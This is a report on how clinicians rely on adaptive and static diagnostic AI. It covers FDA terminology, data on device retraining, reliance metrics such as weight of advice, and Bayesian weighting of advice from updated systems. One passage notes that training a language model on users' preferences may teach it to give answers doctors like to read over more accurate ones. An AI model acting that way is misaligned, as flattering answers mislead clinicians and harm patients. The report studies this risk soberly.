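# Clinicians' reliance on adaptive and static AI diagnostic advice

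## What makes a diagnostic AI adaptive or static?

Diagnostic AI systems are programs that take in information about a patient, such as a scan or blood results, and output a judgement about what is wrong. Most only advise a clinician, who considers the output alongside everything else known about the patient and makes the diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, calls such products "assistive" in its glossary of digital health terms, as opposed to autonomous ones, which might report normal X-rays without a radiologist.

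A static diagnostic AI keeps the model it was released with, while an adaptive one changes after release because its maker retrains it or because it learns from new cases during use. Clinicians get to know a tool by using it, so when the tool changes, some of what they learned can become outdated.

An emergency doctor might look at a chest X-ray and think pneumonia is unlikely, then see that an AI system gives it as the probable diagnosis. The doctor can keep the first opinion, switch to the system's answer, or settle somewhere in between. *Reliance* is how far the doctor's final decision moves towards the advice or agrees with it. *Trust* is what the doctor believes or feels about the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. People can rely on a system without trusting it much. Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025) describe a "use first, trust later" mindset in *Who moved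 my scan?*, an essay on hospitals that adopted AI early.

*Overreliance* is accepting wrong advice, as when the doctor switches to the system's answer but the lungs are clear. *Underreliance* is rejecting correct advice, as when the doctor sticks with the first opinion but the patient does have pneumonia. Both labels depend on which answer was right, so a doctor who follows the AI nine times in ten may be showing neither.

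### From a fixed model to continuous learning

Regulators supplied much of the vocabulary for AI systems that change. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, described a range from "locked" algorithms to continuously learning ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, while an adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process and can therefore give different answers for the same X-ray before and after a change.

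The FDA also divided adaptation into learning and updating. Learning determines how the algorithm should change, for instance from new cases in its training data. Updating puts the new version into use. A model can therefore learn for months on the maker's computers, but doctors in the emergency department use the same version until the update.

A pneumonia detector is at the static end of the range if its maker has frozen its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its output. If it scores an X-ray as 80% likely to show pneumonia today, it will give that X-ray the same score next year. Static algorithms can be simple or complex, and the FDA's examples of locked algorithms range from look-up tables to complex classifiers.

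Some diagnostic AI systems change only when their makers release a new version. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to one of these, Fibresolve, which helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The maker retrained the model under a plan that the FDA had authorised together with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it catches) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it clears). The maker also checked that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients. Clinicians who use such a product work with the same model for long stretches, then with a different one from the day it is updated.

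A maker or hospital could also retrain a copy of the model on local patients. Two hospitals would then run products with the same name that give different answers to the same X-ray. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, note that the 510(k) route, by which most AI devices reach the US market, did not allow this kind of site-specific retraining. Informal adjustment still happens. Raz and colleagues describe "champions" whom vendors pick from hospital staff, and physicians who test where a system is good enough and where its "factory settings" produce too many alerts. Some of that work may leave the model unchanged and affect only which alerts the staff take seriously.

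The most adaptive systems learn continuously, adjusting their models as cases come in, and a doctor may have no release date at which to reassess them from scratch. In this report, an adaptive system is one whose model changes after release because it learns from new data, whether continuously or in scheduled rounds of retraining.

Products built on language models fit this range badly, because much of their behaviour depends on things other than the weights. Suppose the pneumonia adviser is a general language model that reads the image along with the patient's notes. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) lists several ways such a system can change. The maker can upgrade the underlying model, switch to another vendor's, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any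 question), or add and remove restrictions on the output. Worked examples or new data in the prompt also alter the answers without changing any weights, a process called in-context learning.

A product can keep its name when the vendor of its underlying language model changes. It would also still meet the FDA's definition of a "GenAI-enabled device", one in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. But a change of vendor is not learning in the strict sense, since the new model need not have learned anything from the cases the old one handled. A language-model product can therefore change a great deal without being adaptive. Doctors face much the same practical problem as with an adaptive product, because their past experience with it may no longer apply.

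Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Under the FDA's 2019 wording, such a model is not locked, even though nothing about it has changed. It makes more sense to call a system static when the same input goes to the same model, and to treat random variation as a separate property. With language models, it also helps to ask which component changed and what it changed in response to.

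### How often authorised devices change

The most careful count of updates to AI devices in the United States is now out of date. Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public approval documents up to July 2023 and grouped 567 approvals into 416 distinct AI devices. They counted an approval as an update when the maker had compared the product with its own earlier AI device of the same class. By that rule, 101 devices had been updated at least once, and makers reported retraining six of them on new data.

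Many of the devices were too new to have had much chance of an update, so Wu and colleagues also estimated the rates by age. About 20% of devices had received some type of update by two years and 30% by four. An estimated 1.4% had been retrained by two years, and the estimate levelled off at 1.7%.

Most updates added capabilities. The makers of 55 devices introduced a new prediction task, such as extending software that detected wrist fractures to cover ankles and elbows. Others made their product accept a new type of image or run on new machines. These additions don't necessarily change a device's output for tasks it already performed.

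The retraining count of six is probably too low. The makers of 22 devices reported a change to the model but described it only in vague phrases such as "additional algorithmic enhancements", and some of those changes may have been retraining. The count also includes only changes that led to a new approval, so it misses any that were too minor to need one. Makers that did acknowledge retraining disclosed little about it. One mentioned a larger database, and another said its training set had 400 scans.

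No later count of retrained devices seems to exist, even though the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to extract information from the public summaries of devices authorised up to July 2025. They found that 66% mentioned changes in algorithm or software relative to an earlier device. This figure does not measure how often products change after release, because the earlier device is the one the maker chose as a benchmark for approval, and it may be a competitor's.

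*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) counted AI devices with an authorised plan that lets the maker carry out specified later changes without a new application. It found 43 among the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data to April 2026, identified 34 radiology AI devices with a plan, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Retraining was among the most common planned changes. A maker with a plan may not have used it, so the current rate of retraining is unknown.

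In October 2026, Afdideh and colleagues still described marketed AI devices as generally locked after authorisation. According to Raz and colleagues, makers often switch off a system's capacity to learn when they deploy it, because a system that kept learning might need FDA approval again. A doctor who uses AI to help read a chest X-ray is therefore most likely seeing the output of a fixed model, or of one that changes at long intervals.

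### Change, improvement and what the clinician knows

Learning does not necessarily make an AI better, though people readily assume it does. An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows why that assumption is unsafe. They trained models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays from three US hospitals. They then retrained each model at the other two hospitals on 5,000 local images and tested it again at both the new site and the original one. They measured performance by AUC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of patients with and without the condition.

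Retraining raised scores at the new hospital in all six pairings, by 0.075 on average, but lowered scores at the original hospital by an average of 0.176. One model, trained at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, scored 0.645 on patients from a Boston hospital. Retraining on Boston images raised that score to 0.883 but lowered the model's score on the Maryland patients from 0.835 to 0.691. Whether the update improved the model therefore depends on which hospital's doctors are using it.

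Wu and colleagues retrained all the model's weights on the new images alone, and they acknowledge that choices such as mixing data or freezing part of the network can alter the result. Retraining therefore risks worse performance at the original site, but the size of the drop in this experiment is little guide to commercial products. Under the definition of continual learning in the FDA's glossary, a model must take in new data "while retaining prior knowledge", so some retrained models do not count as adaptive by that standard.

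A fixed model, such as the doctor's pneumonia detector, can lose accuracy even though its weights stay the same. Patients, scanners and medical practice change, and the model can do worse under the new conditions, a problem known as drift. Moving a model to another hospital can also reduce its accuracy. Wu and colleagues cite a widely used sepsis prediction model from the software company Epic, which performed much worse in a new hospital setting than initial reports had suggested.

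Clinicians may not know whether a system is adaptive or static. A doctor may believe that a system learns from every case because the brochure mentions machine learning, even though its maker froze it before release. Another may use a new version for months without noticing the change. Beliefs about whether a system learns can therefore affect reliance even when the software has not changed. An experimenter can test this by giving two groups the same advice but telling one that the algorithm learns and the other that it does not, so that any difference in reliance comes from the description.

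Clinicians in ordinary practice depend on makers to tell them about changes to a device. According to Eglovitch, 74% of the change control plans that Dabek and colleagues examined described how the maker would notify users. Of the devices with such a plan, only 33% relied on a notice in the software itself, while 70% relied on revised labelling or instructions for use, which a busy doctor could easily miss.

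Software that adjusts to its users can also appear to be learning about a disease when it is not. Suppose one doctor sets a pneumonia detector to flag only strong suspicions, while a colleague sets it to flag every faint shadow. If the software saves both settings, the two doctors will get different outputs for the same X-ray, even though the model's estimate of the chance of pneumonia is the same.

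The FDA's 2019 paper counted both adjustment to a local patient population and adjustment to a specific physician's preferences as adaptation, but the two have different implications for reliance. New cases with confirmed diagnoses can make a model more accurate, while a record of one doctor's preferences mainly makes it more agreeable to that doctor, unless those preferences happen to favor correct diagnoses. This distinction is less clear for language models because, as Rosenthal and colleagues point out, developers can train them directly on users' preferences. Such training changes the model's weights, but may teach it to give the kind of answer doctors like to read rather than a more accurate one.

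### The proposal for dynamic deployment

Rosenthal and colleagues consider freezing models a poor fit for language models in particular, and they want clinical trials to allow systems that keep changing. In what they call the linear approach, developers train a model, freeze it, release it and then monitor it. In their alternative, *dynamic deployment*, training, use and monitoring all happen at once. The system's weights, instructions or interface change in response to patient outcomes, expert reviews of its output and user feedback. Rosenthal and colleagues treat the linear approach as a special case of dynamic deployment with all the feedback removed.

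Proponents of dynamic deployment cite early-stage drug trials as a precedent. For more than 30 years, some researchers have used results from earlier participants in these trials to adjust which treatment later ones receive. The analogy is helpful but incomplete, because the drug stays the same in those trials, while dynamic deployment changes the AI system being tested. Results from the first hundred patients may therefore describe a different version of the system from the one used for the thousandth.

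The proposal also counts the users and the workflow, along with the model, as part of the intervention. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that separating each part's contribution may not be feasible, and argue that it is unnecessary as long as one measures how the whole system performs for patients. But without that separation, reliance is harder to study. If pneumonia diagnoses improved over a year, the overall result would not show whether the model had become more accurate or the doctors had learned when to ignore it. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review of trial designs, separates two tasks that dynamic deployment combines: trials estimate the effect on patients, while routine monitoring determines when a deployed model needs a new formal evaluation.

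Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the risks of continuous learning might outweigh its benefits in surgical robotics and in systems that run with no human in the loop. They also expect it to help less with image-based diagnosis, which has a highly predictable structure, than with less structured tasks such as writing clinical notes.

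## How is a clinician's reliance on AI advice measured?

To measure reliance, researchers have to separate the effect of the advice from what the doctor would have decided anyway. Most do this by asking for the same judgement before and after the advice, a design psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The "judge" is the person who decides, and the "advisor" can be another person or an algorithm.

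Suppose the emergency doctor looks at the chest X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%, recording that figure before seeing any advice. The AI system then displays its own estimate of 80%. The doctor considers the case again, free to keep the first figure or change it, and ends at 50%. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

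$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}} = \frac{50 - 30}{80 - 30} = 0.4$$

A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The formula does not include the true diagnosis, so a weight of 0.4 may be too much or too little reliance.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was low-quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. The description was the only characteristic that independently predicted the overall weight people gave to advice.

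Physicians can give advice a similar weight. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 physicians in Vienna to rate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their records. The physicians then saw an estimate from what they believed was an AI system and rated each patient again. The median weight they gave the estimate was 0.33. They did not change their ratings in 30% of cases, and the median weight in the remaining cases was 0.5.

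An average weight on advice can describe a way of using advice that hardly anyone follows. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) explain in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has a mean weight on advice of 0.3, even though they never choose an answer between their own and the advice.

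Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, split reliance into two stages, whether people use the advice at all and how much they change their answers if they do. They gave laypeople identical advice labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. The label changed how often people used the advice, but made little difference to how much those who used it changed their answers. Among 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion, the label didn't change how often they used the advice, and both groups adjusted their answers about 30% of the time. An experiment on learning labels should report both stages, since a label could affect only one of them.

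### Limits of the formula

When the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Laxar and colleagues dropped 72 evaluations (3.8%) in which the physician's ratings matched the advice. But matching advice can have an effect, for instance by making a doctor confident enough to skip another test. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that near-matches are also a problem. A doctor who starts at 78%, sees advice of 80% and ends at 84% gets a weight of 3, though the estimate moved only six points.

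Weights below 0 or above 1 can also be genuine. If the doctor who started at 30% and saw 80% ended at 90%, the weight would be 1.2, perhaps because the advice prompted the doctor to look more closely and find further signs of pneumonia. Ending at 20% would give −0.2. Researchers usually cap extreme values, but at different limits. Laxar and colleagues limited weights to between 0 and 1. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) used limits of −1 and 1, while Vodrahalli and colleagues used −5 and 5. A weight of −3 would enter the three analyses as 0, −1 and −3 respectively, so it is risky to compare averages across papers.

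In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a regression instead of the division. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in microscope images, first alone and later with AI advice. The regression predicted the final estimate from the first estimate and the advice. The advice had nearly as much influence as the experts' own first estimates, and its influence grew under time pressure. Such a regression can include cases in which the advice matches the first estimate, but it gives an average for the group rather than a weight for each decision.

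Another formula, which Rosbach and colleagues also discuss, uses absolute distances to keep every value between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The doctor who went from 30% to 50% again scores 0.4. But a doctor who saw advice of 80% and moved away from it, from 30% to 20%, would score 0.14, as if they had moved slightly toward it.

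### Yes-or-no diagnoses

Many diagnostic decisions are choices between categories rather than percentages. If the doctor can answer only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", the weight of advice is 0 or 1 when the doctor and the AI disagree and undefined when they agree, so researchers count switches instead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes it as a share of all decisions. If a doctor and an AI initially disagree on 10 of 100 X-rays and the doctor switches on two, the switch fraction is 20% under the first definition and 2% under the second.

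Researchers also count how often clinicians change a dose after seeing AI advice. In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). A small change counts the same as a large one in this figure.

A clinician who switches to the AI's diagnosis may correct a mistake or replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Two measures distinguish these outcomes, and Raees and Papangelis trace both to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%.

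Küper and colleagues applied the measures to 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience. Each judged 24 skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's position on the same scale, and could then move the slider. The researchers had told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and had made it wrong on five of the 24 lesions. The informative cases came out as follows:

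| Before the final answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 487 | 82 |

Relative AI reliance was 10.04% (139 of 1,384), and relative self-reliance was 85.6% (487 of 569). The dermatologists mostly kept their first answers, and their average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

The two percentages need to be read together, because a doctor who ignored all advice would score 0% on relative AI reliance and 100% on relative self-reliance, while one who always followed it would score the reverse. For a doctor who switched answers at random, the two would add up to about 100%. The dermatologists' scores add up to 95.6%, so they gave up a correct answer after wrong advice (14.4% of the time) slightly more often than they gave up a wrong answer after correct advice (10.0%).

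The scoring may partly explain why the dermatologists seemed unable to tell good advice from bad. Küper and colleagues counted slider positions from 41 to 60 as wrong whether the lesion was malignant or benign. Suppose a dermatologist starts at 65, sees that the AI's rating is 20 and moves to 58. If the lesion is malignant, this counts as losing a correct answer. If it is benign, the same move counts as no reliance, because 58 is still wrong. The weight of advice is 0.16 in both cases. By that measure, the study's dermatologists moved slightly further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice.

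A simpler definition of overreliance can mislead. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, anyone who gives a wrong final answer after wrong advice has overrelied. In the same data, that happened in 625 (56%) of the 1,115 cases in which the AI was wrong. But in 543 of those cases, the dermatologist had already been wrong before seeing the advice. In the other 82, the dermatologist changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

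### A language model with citations

Physicians followed advice far more often in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built CORA, a language model system that searches medical texts, answers a question and displays the passages it cites. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's choice, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

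Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%. Compared with the dermatologists in the slider study, these physicians accepted much more of the correct advice and resisted less of the incorrect advice. Their two scores add up to almost 129%, so they distinguished correct from incorrect advice to a considerable degree.

The gap between the studies may come from their different tasks and answer formats, so it doesn't show that language models are more persuasive than image classifiers. A cited passage can settle a written question about treatment, but a number on a slider gives a dermatologist little to check. The multiple-choice format also had no uncertain middle range where a partial change of mind would count as a wrong answer.

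Physicians did better on one measure and worse on the other when they judged at least one citation supportive. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to its answer in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) if they judged a citation supportive and in 17 of 50 (34.0%) if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in eight of 23 cases (34.8%) if they judged a citation supportive and in 23 of 25 (92.0%) if they did not.

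These figures are suggestive, but the second comparison involves only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already leaning towards it may have rated the passages more generously. To test whether apparent support causes the switching, researchers would have to vary citation quality separately from the correctness of the answer, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

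### Advice before or after the first opinion

Asking for a first opinion can change the decision that follows. A doctor who has committed to "no pneumonia" may defend that answer, or may notice a mistake by looking again. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate CORA's influence from the effect of a second look. Physicians abandoned 23 correct answers, 17 after wrong advice and six after CORA had confirmed the answer, which hints that second thoughts matter.

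Rosbach and colleagues put two weeks between the unaided reading and the one with AI, which made it harder for the experts to remember their first estimates. But people who read the same image twice may give different estimates even without advice, so the difference between the two readings can include this variation as well as the AI's effect.

If the AI's output is on the screen from the start, researchers can't record the doctor's first opinion. They can still estimate the AI's influence by comparing cases with advice to similar cases without it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes such an experiment, in which 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patients. For some patients they saw no extra information, and for others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an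 AI suggestion with an explanation. The AI suggestions shifted prescriptions significantly. This design comes closer to a tool that displays its result as soon as the doctor opens the case, but it measures only the average shift. It can't be used to calculate weight of advice, relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance, which all depend on identifying the individual decisions that the advice changed.

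There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians do better when they see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own assessment. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians and found one that compared the two orders. Clinicians in that study performed better when they saw the recommendation first. They may have done so by following a good system more often, so the result doesn't show that they would have caught its errors.

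Most of the detailed evidence on reliance comes from studies in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis found a two-step or multi-step procedure in 20 of their 22 experiments, and 20 of the 22 mainly used laypeople.

### Hospital records

Hospital records may show how often doctors' final diagnoses agree with an AI system's, or how often doctors override its recommendations, but they usually don't show what the doctor would have thought without the AI. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that, with numerical predictions, a person whose final answer is close to the model's may have changed their mind a lot or may have been close to it all along.

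Two hypothetical hospitals each use an AI system on 100 X-rays. At the first, the doctors would have agreed with the AI on 90 X-rays without seeing its advice, and they agree on 92 after seeing it. At the second, they would have agreed on 60, and they agree on 84 after seeing the advice. The first hospital has the higher agreement rate, but its doctors switched to the AI's answer in only two of 10 disagreements, compared with 24 of 40 at the second.

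Override rates have the same weakness, since they measure how often doctors disagree with the AI. An override may also be the right decision, but researchers can tell only if someone later establishes the true diagnosis independently of the AI. With an adaptive system, agreement can also rise after an update because the new version makes fewer mistakes, even if doctors are no more willing to follow its advice than before.

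Agreement is nevertheless a popular measure, used by eight of the 18 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured what clinicians did with advice. Five counted switches in a yes-or-no decision, and two used weight of advice. Only two of the review's 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. A hospital could get stronger evidence by asking doctors to record a provisional diagnosis before the AI's output appears, at least for a sample of cases, but this would add work and change the routine being studied.

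### Trust questionnaires

Asking doctors whether they trust a system is much easier than recording every decision twice, but their answers only loosely predict their behaviour. Küper and colleagues measured dermatologists' trust with a five-item questionnaire, and the scores explained 5.8% of the variation in weight of advice. They report that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in relative AI reliance and 21% in relative self-reliance, but their test statistics correspond to about 6% and 4%. Dermatologists with more trust had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, which suggests that trust made them more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice.

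Trust can also differ between two systems that doctors rely on about equally. In Laxar and colleagues' experiment, both versions of the AI gave the same survival estimates, but one also displayed reasons. The median weight physicians gave the advice was 0.31 with reasons and 0.35 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, their median trust score was 7 out of 10 for the version with reasons and 4 for the other. They rated their trust in each version separately more than seven months after the last session, so memory may have exaggerated the contrast.

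Questionnaires may still help to identify which doctors are inclined to follow AI. In the same experiment, physicians who reported more trust in the software overall tended to give its advice more weight, with a correlation of 0.56. Jackson and colleagues likewise conclude that clinicians' attitudes towards AI guided their acceptance of its recommendations in 10 of 11 studies. But a questionnaire is a poor way to decide which version of a system doctors will follow more. In the intensive care experiment on drug doses, doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions.

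One reason for the mismatch is that a questionnaire usually gives one score for the whole system, while doctors decide case by case. A doctor may trust the pneumonia detector in general but overrule it for a patient with scarred lungs. Telling doctors that a system learns could therefore raise their trust scores without changing their diagnoses.

### Is reliance too narrow a target?

In their position paper *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that research on clinical decision support depends too heavily on measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task ("TRAP"). They object to the assumption that clinicians simply accept or reject a recommendation. A doctor may follow part of a treatment plan, or get an idea from it that leads to a different plan. Weight of advice can measure how far a doctor's numerical estimate moves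 toward the AI's, but it is not obvious how to measure the distance between a doctor's first thoughts and three paragraphs from a language model.

An experiment may also test only a small part of a doctor's job. Suppose the AI wrongly suggests pneumonia and the doctor, now unsure, orders a scan that reveals a blood clot in the lung. A study that recorded only whether the doctor diagnosed pneumonia could count this as harmful reliance, although the patient benefited. Sivaraman and colleagues similarly point out that wrong advice that "misleads" clinicians in a study might also have prompted a test or an earlier follow-up. They add that clinicians use AI for purposes other than reaching a decision, such as using its explanations to justify a decision to colleagues.

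They want to keep measuring reliance, and accept that calibrating it is essential when opaque, error-prone systems perform critical tasks. They also want experiments to place the AI within the clinician's wider workflow. For example, a study could ask radiologists to write diagnoses as they would for a real patient, instead of recording only clicks to accept or reject the AI's advice.

CORA's results are a good reason to keep measuring reliance. By accuracy alone, CORA was a clear success, with 37 of the 46 physicians improving and only one getting worse. The accuracy figures did not show that physicians abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure, so similar problems could easily have gone unnoticed elsewhere.

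Comparing adaptive and static systems also requires measuring reliance, to separate changes in the model from changes in how clinicians use it. Jackson and colleagues recommend measuring clinicians' attitudes, their actions, and the performance of the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together. Only five of the 45 studies they reviewed measured attitudes, actions and performance.

The critique does limit how widely a reliance score applies. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that results may not carry over when AI has a different role in the workflow. A dermatologist who gives little weight to an AI's second opinion when marking an estimate on a slider might respond quite differently to an alert that interrupts a clinic, even if the same model produced both.

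## How much weight should a clinician give advice from a system that changes?

Measuring how much clinicians rely on advice doesn't show whether they use it well. The usual standard for judging that is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability a person should reach after combining an earlier estimate with new evidence. Following an adaptive system less than a static one is a mistake only if it takes clinicians further from that probability.

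Suppose the emergency doctor again puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%, but the AI system now gives a plain yes or no. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, and its answer is yes. Of 1,000 patients like this one, 300 have pneumonia and the system flags 255 of them. It also wrongly flags 105 of the other 700. So 255 of the 360 flagged patients have pneumonia, or about 71%:

$$P(\text{pneumonia} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.85}{0.30 \times 0.85 + 0.70 \times 0.15} \approx 0.71$$

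A "no" would lower the doctor's estimate to 7%. The same "yes" should raise one doctor's estimate from 10% to 39% and another's from 50% to 85%, so no single weight of advice is right for every patient.

A doctor who accepts the advice when it is 71% likely to be right will be wrong about 29% of such patients. If reliance is scored by outcome, each of those errors counts as overreliance, even though following the advice was sensible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by defining overreliance as choosing the AI's answer, in cases where the person and the AI disagree, more often than an ideal Bayesian would.

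Guo and colleagues distinguish between the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. A doctor could side with the AI in the right share of disagreements and still pick the wrong ones. They measure both losses by their effect on results, because how often a person follows the AI hardly matters when the two are equally uninformative.

### What an update does to a track record

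In practice, the doctor has to estimate the system's accuracy. Suppose the doctor has checked 100 of its answers against confirmed diagnoses and found 85 correct. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, describe a standard way to turn such a record into a prediction. Before seeing any results, the doctor treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After $r$ correct answers in $n$ cases, the expected accuracy is

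$$\frac{r + 1}{n + 2} = \frac{86}{102} \approx 0.843$$

Babic and colleagues stress that two people can hold the same estimate with different firmness, which they call resilience. Someone who has seen 30 heads in 100 coin tosses and someone who has seen three in 10 may both put the chance of heads at 0.3, but the next few tosses should change the second person's estimate more.

When the maker updates the system, the old record is still somewhat relevant to the new version, though how much is a matter of judgement. If the doctor counts each old case as a fifth of a new one, the record shrinks from 85 of 100 to 17 of 20.

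| | Full record (85 of 100) | Discounted record (17 of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Standard deviation | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| Expected accuracy after one further error | 0.835 | 0.783 |
| Chance of pneumonia after a "yes", starting from 30% | 70% | 66% |
| The same chance after the further error | 68% | 61% |

For a single patient, the weight a clinician gives a system's advice should depend only on the system's expected accuracy. A system with an expected accuracy of 0.82 deserves the same weight whether its record covers 20 cases or 2,000, because the chances that it is better or worse than expected balance out. An update should therefore change that weight only if it changes the expected accuracy, not if it just makes the clinician less sure of it.

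The drop from 0.843 to 0.818 comes entirely from the uniform prior, which has an average of 0.5 and affects the estimate more when the record is short. A doctor who already expected such systems to be right about 85% of the time would expect the same accuracy before and after the update. Good validation data could justify giving the advice more weight than before the update. If the maker showed that the new version was right for 90 of 100 comparable patients, adding those cases to the discounted record would raise expected accuracy to 0.885, and a "yes" should then raise the doctor's probability for the diagnosis from 30% to 77%.

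Over many patients, the uncertainty does matter, because a doctor who is less certain of the system's accuracy should revise that estimate faster. One further error lowers expected accuracy by 0.008 on the full record and by 0.036 on the discounted one. A further correct answer should likewise raise it more on the discounted record. But even on the discounted record, one error is a poor reason to ignore the advice, because a "yes" should still roughly double the doctor's estimate of the probability of disease, from 30% to 61%.

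With a continuously learning system, the doctor could reduce the weight of all earlier cases by 5% whenever a new one arrives, instead of discounting the record once. The record would then never count for more than 20 cases, however long the doctor used the system, and the doctor would always have to be ready to revise their judgment of it. Drift can also justify discounting a static system's record, though perhaps more slowly.

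### What the calculation assumes

The example uses one accuracy figure for both sensitivity and specificity. A real doctor would need to estimate them separately, and the sensitivity estimate might rest on only 30 pneumonia patients out of 100 cases. The example also assumes that the system is as accurate for this patient as for those in the record, although an update can change which cases it gets wrong. The doctor also needs to find out the true diagnoses to keep and revise the record.

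The most doubtful assumption is that the AI's errors are independent of the doctor's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with an example in which a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, while two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI merely repeats what the doctor noticed on the same X-ray, the chance stays at 6.5%.

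Amin and colleagues measure this overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the doctor already has. Suppose the AI's information is as precise as the doctor's, and the doctor already has half of the AI's cues. By their formula, the AI then adds only a third as much precision as it would if all its cues were new. A doctor who ignores the overlap counts the shared evidence twice and can end up worse off than with no advice.

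How much weight an updated system deserves therefore depends partly on how it improved. In their model, a system that improves by extracting more from the same kinds of data keeps roughly the same overlap with the doctor. The overlap can change when the system gains access to new kinds of data. A pneumonia detector may deserve more weight if it starts using blood results the doctor has not seen. If it starts reading the doctor's notes, its advice may partly repeat the doctor's own opinion.

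### How radiologists depart from Bayes' rule

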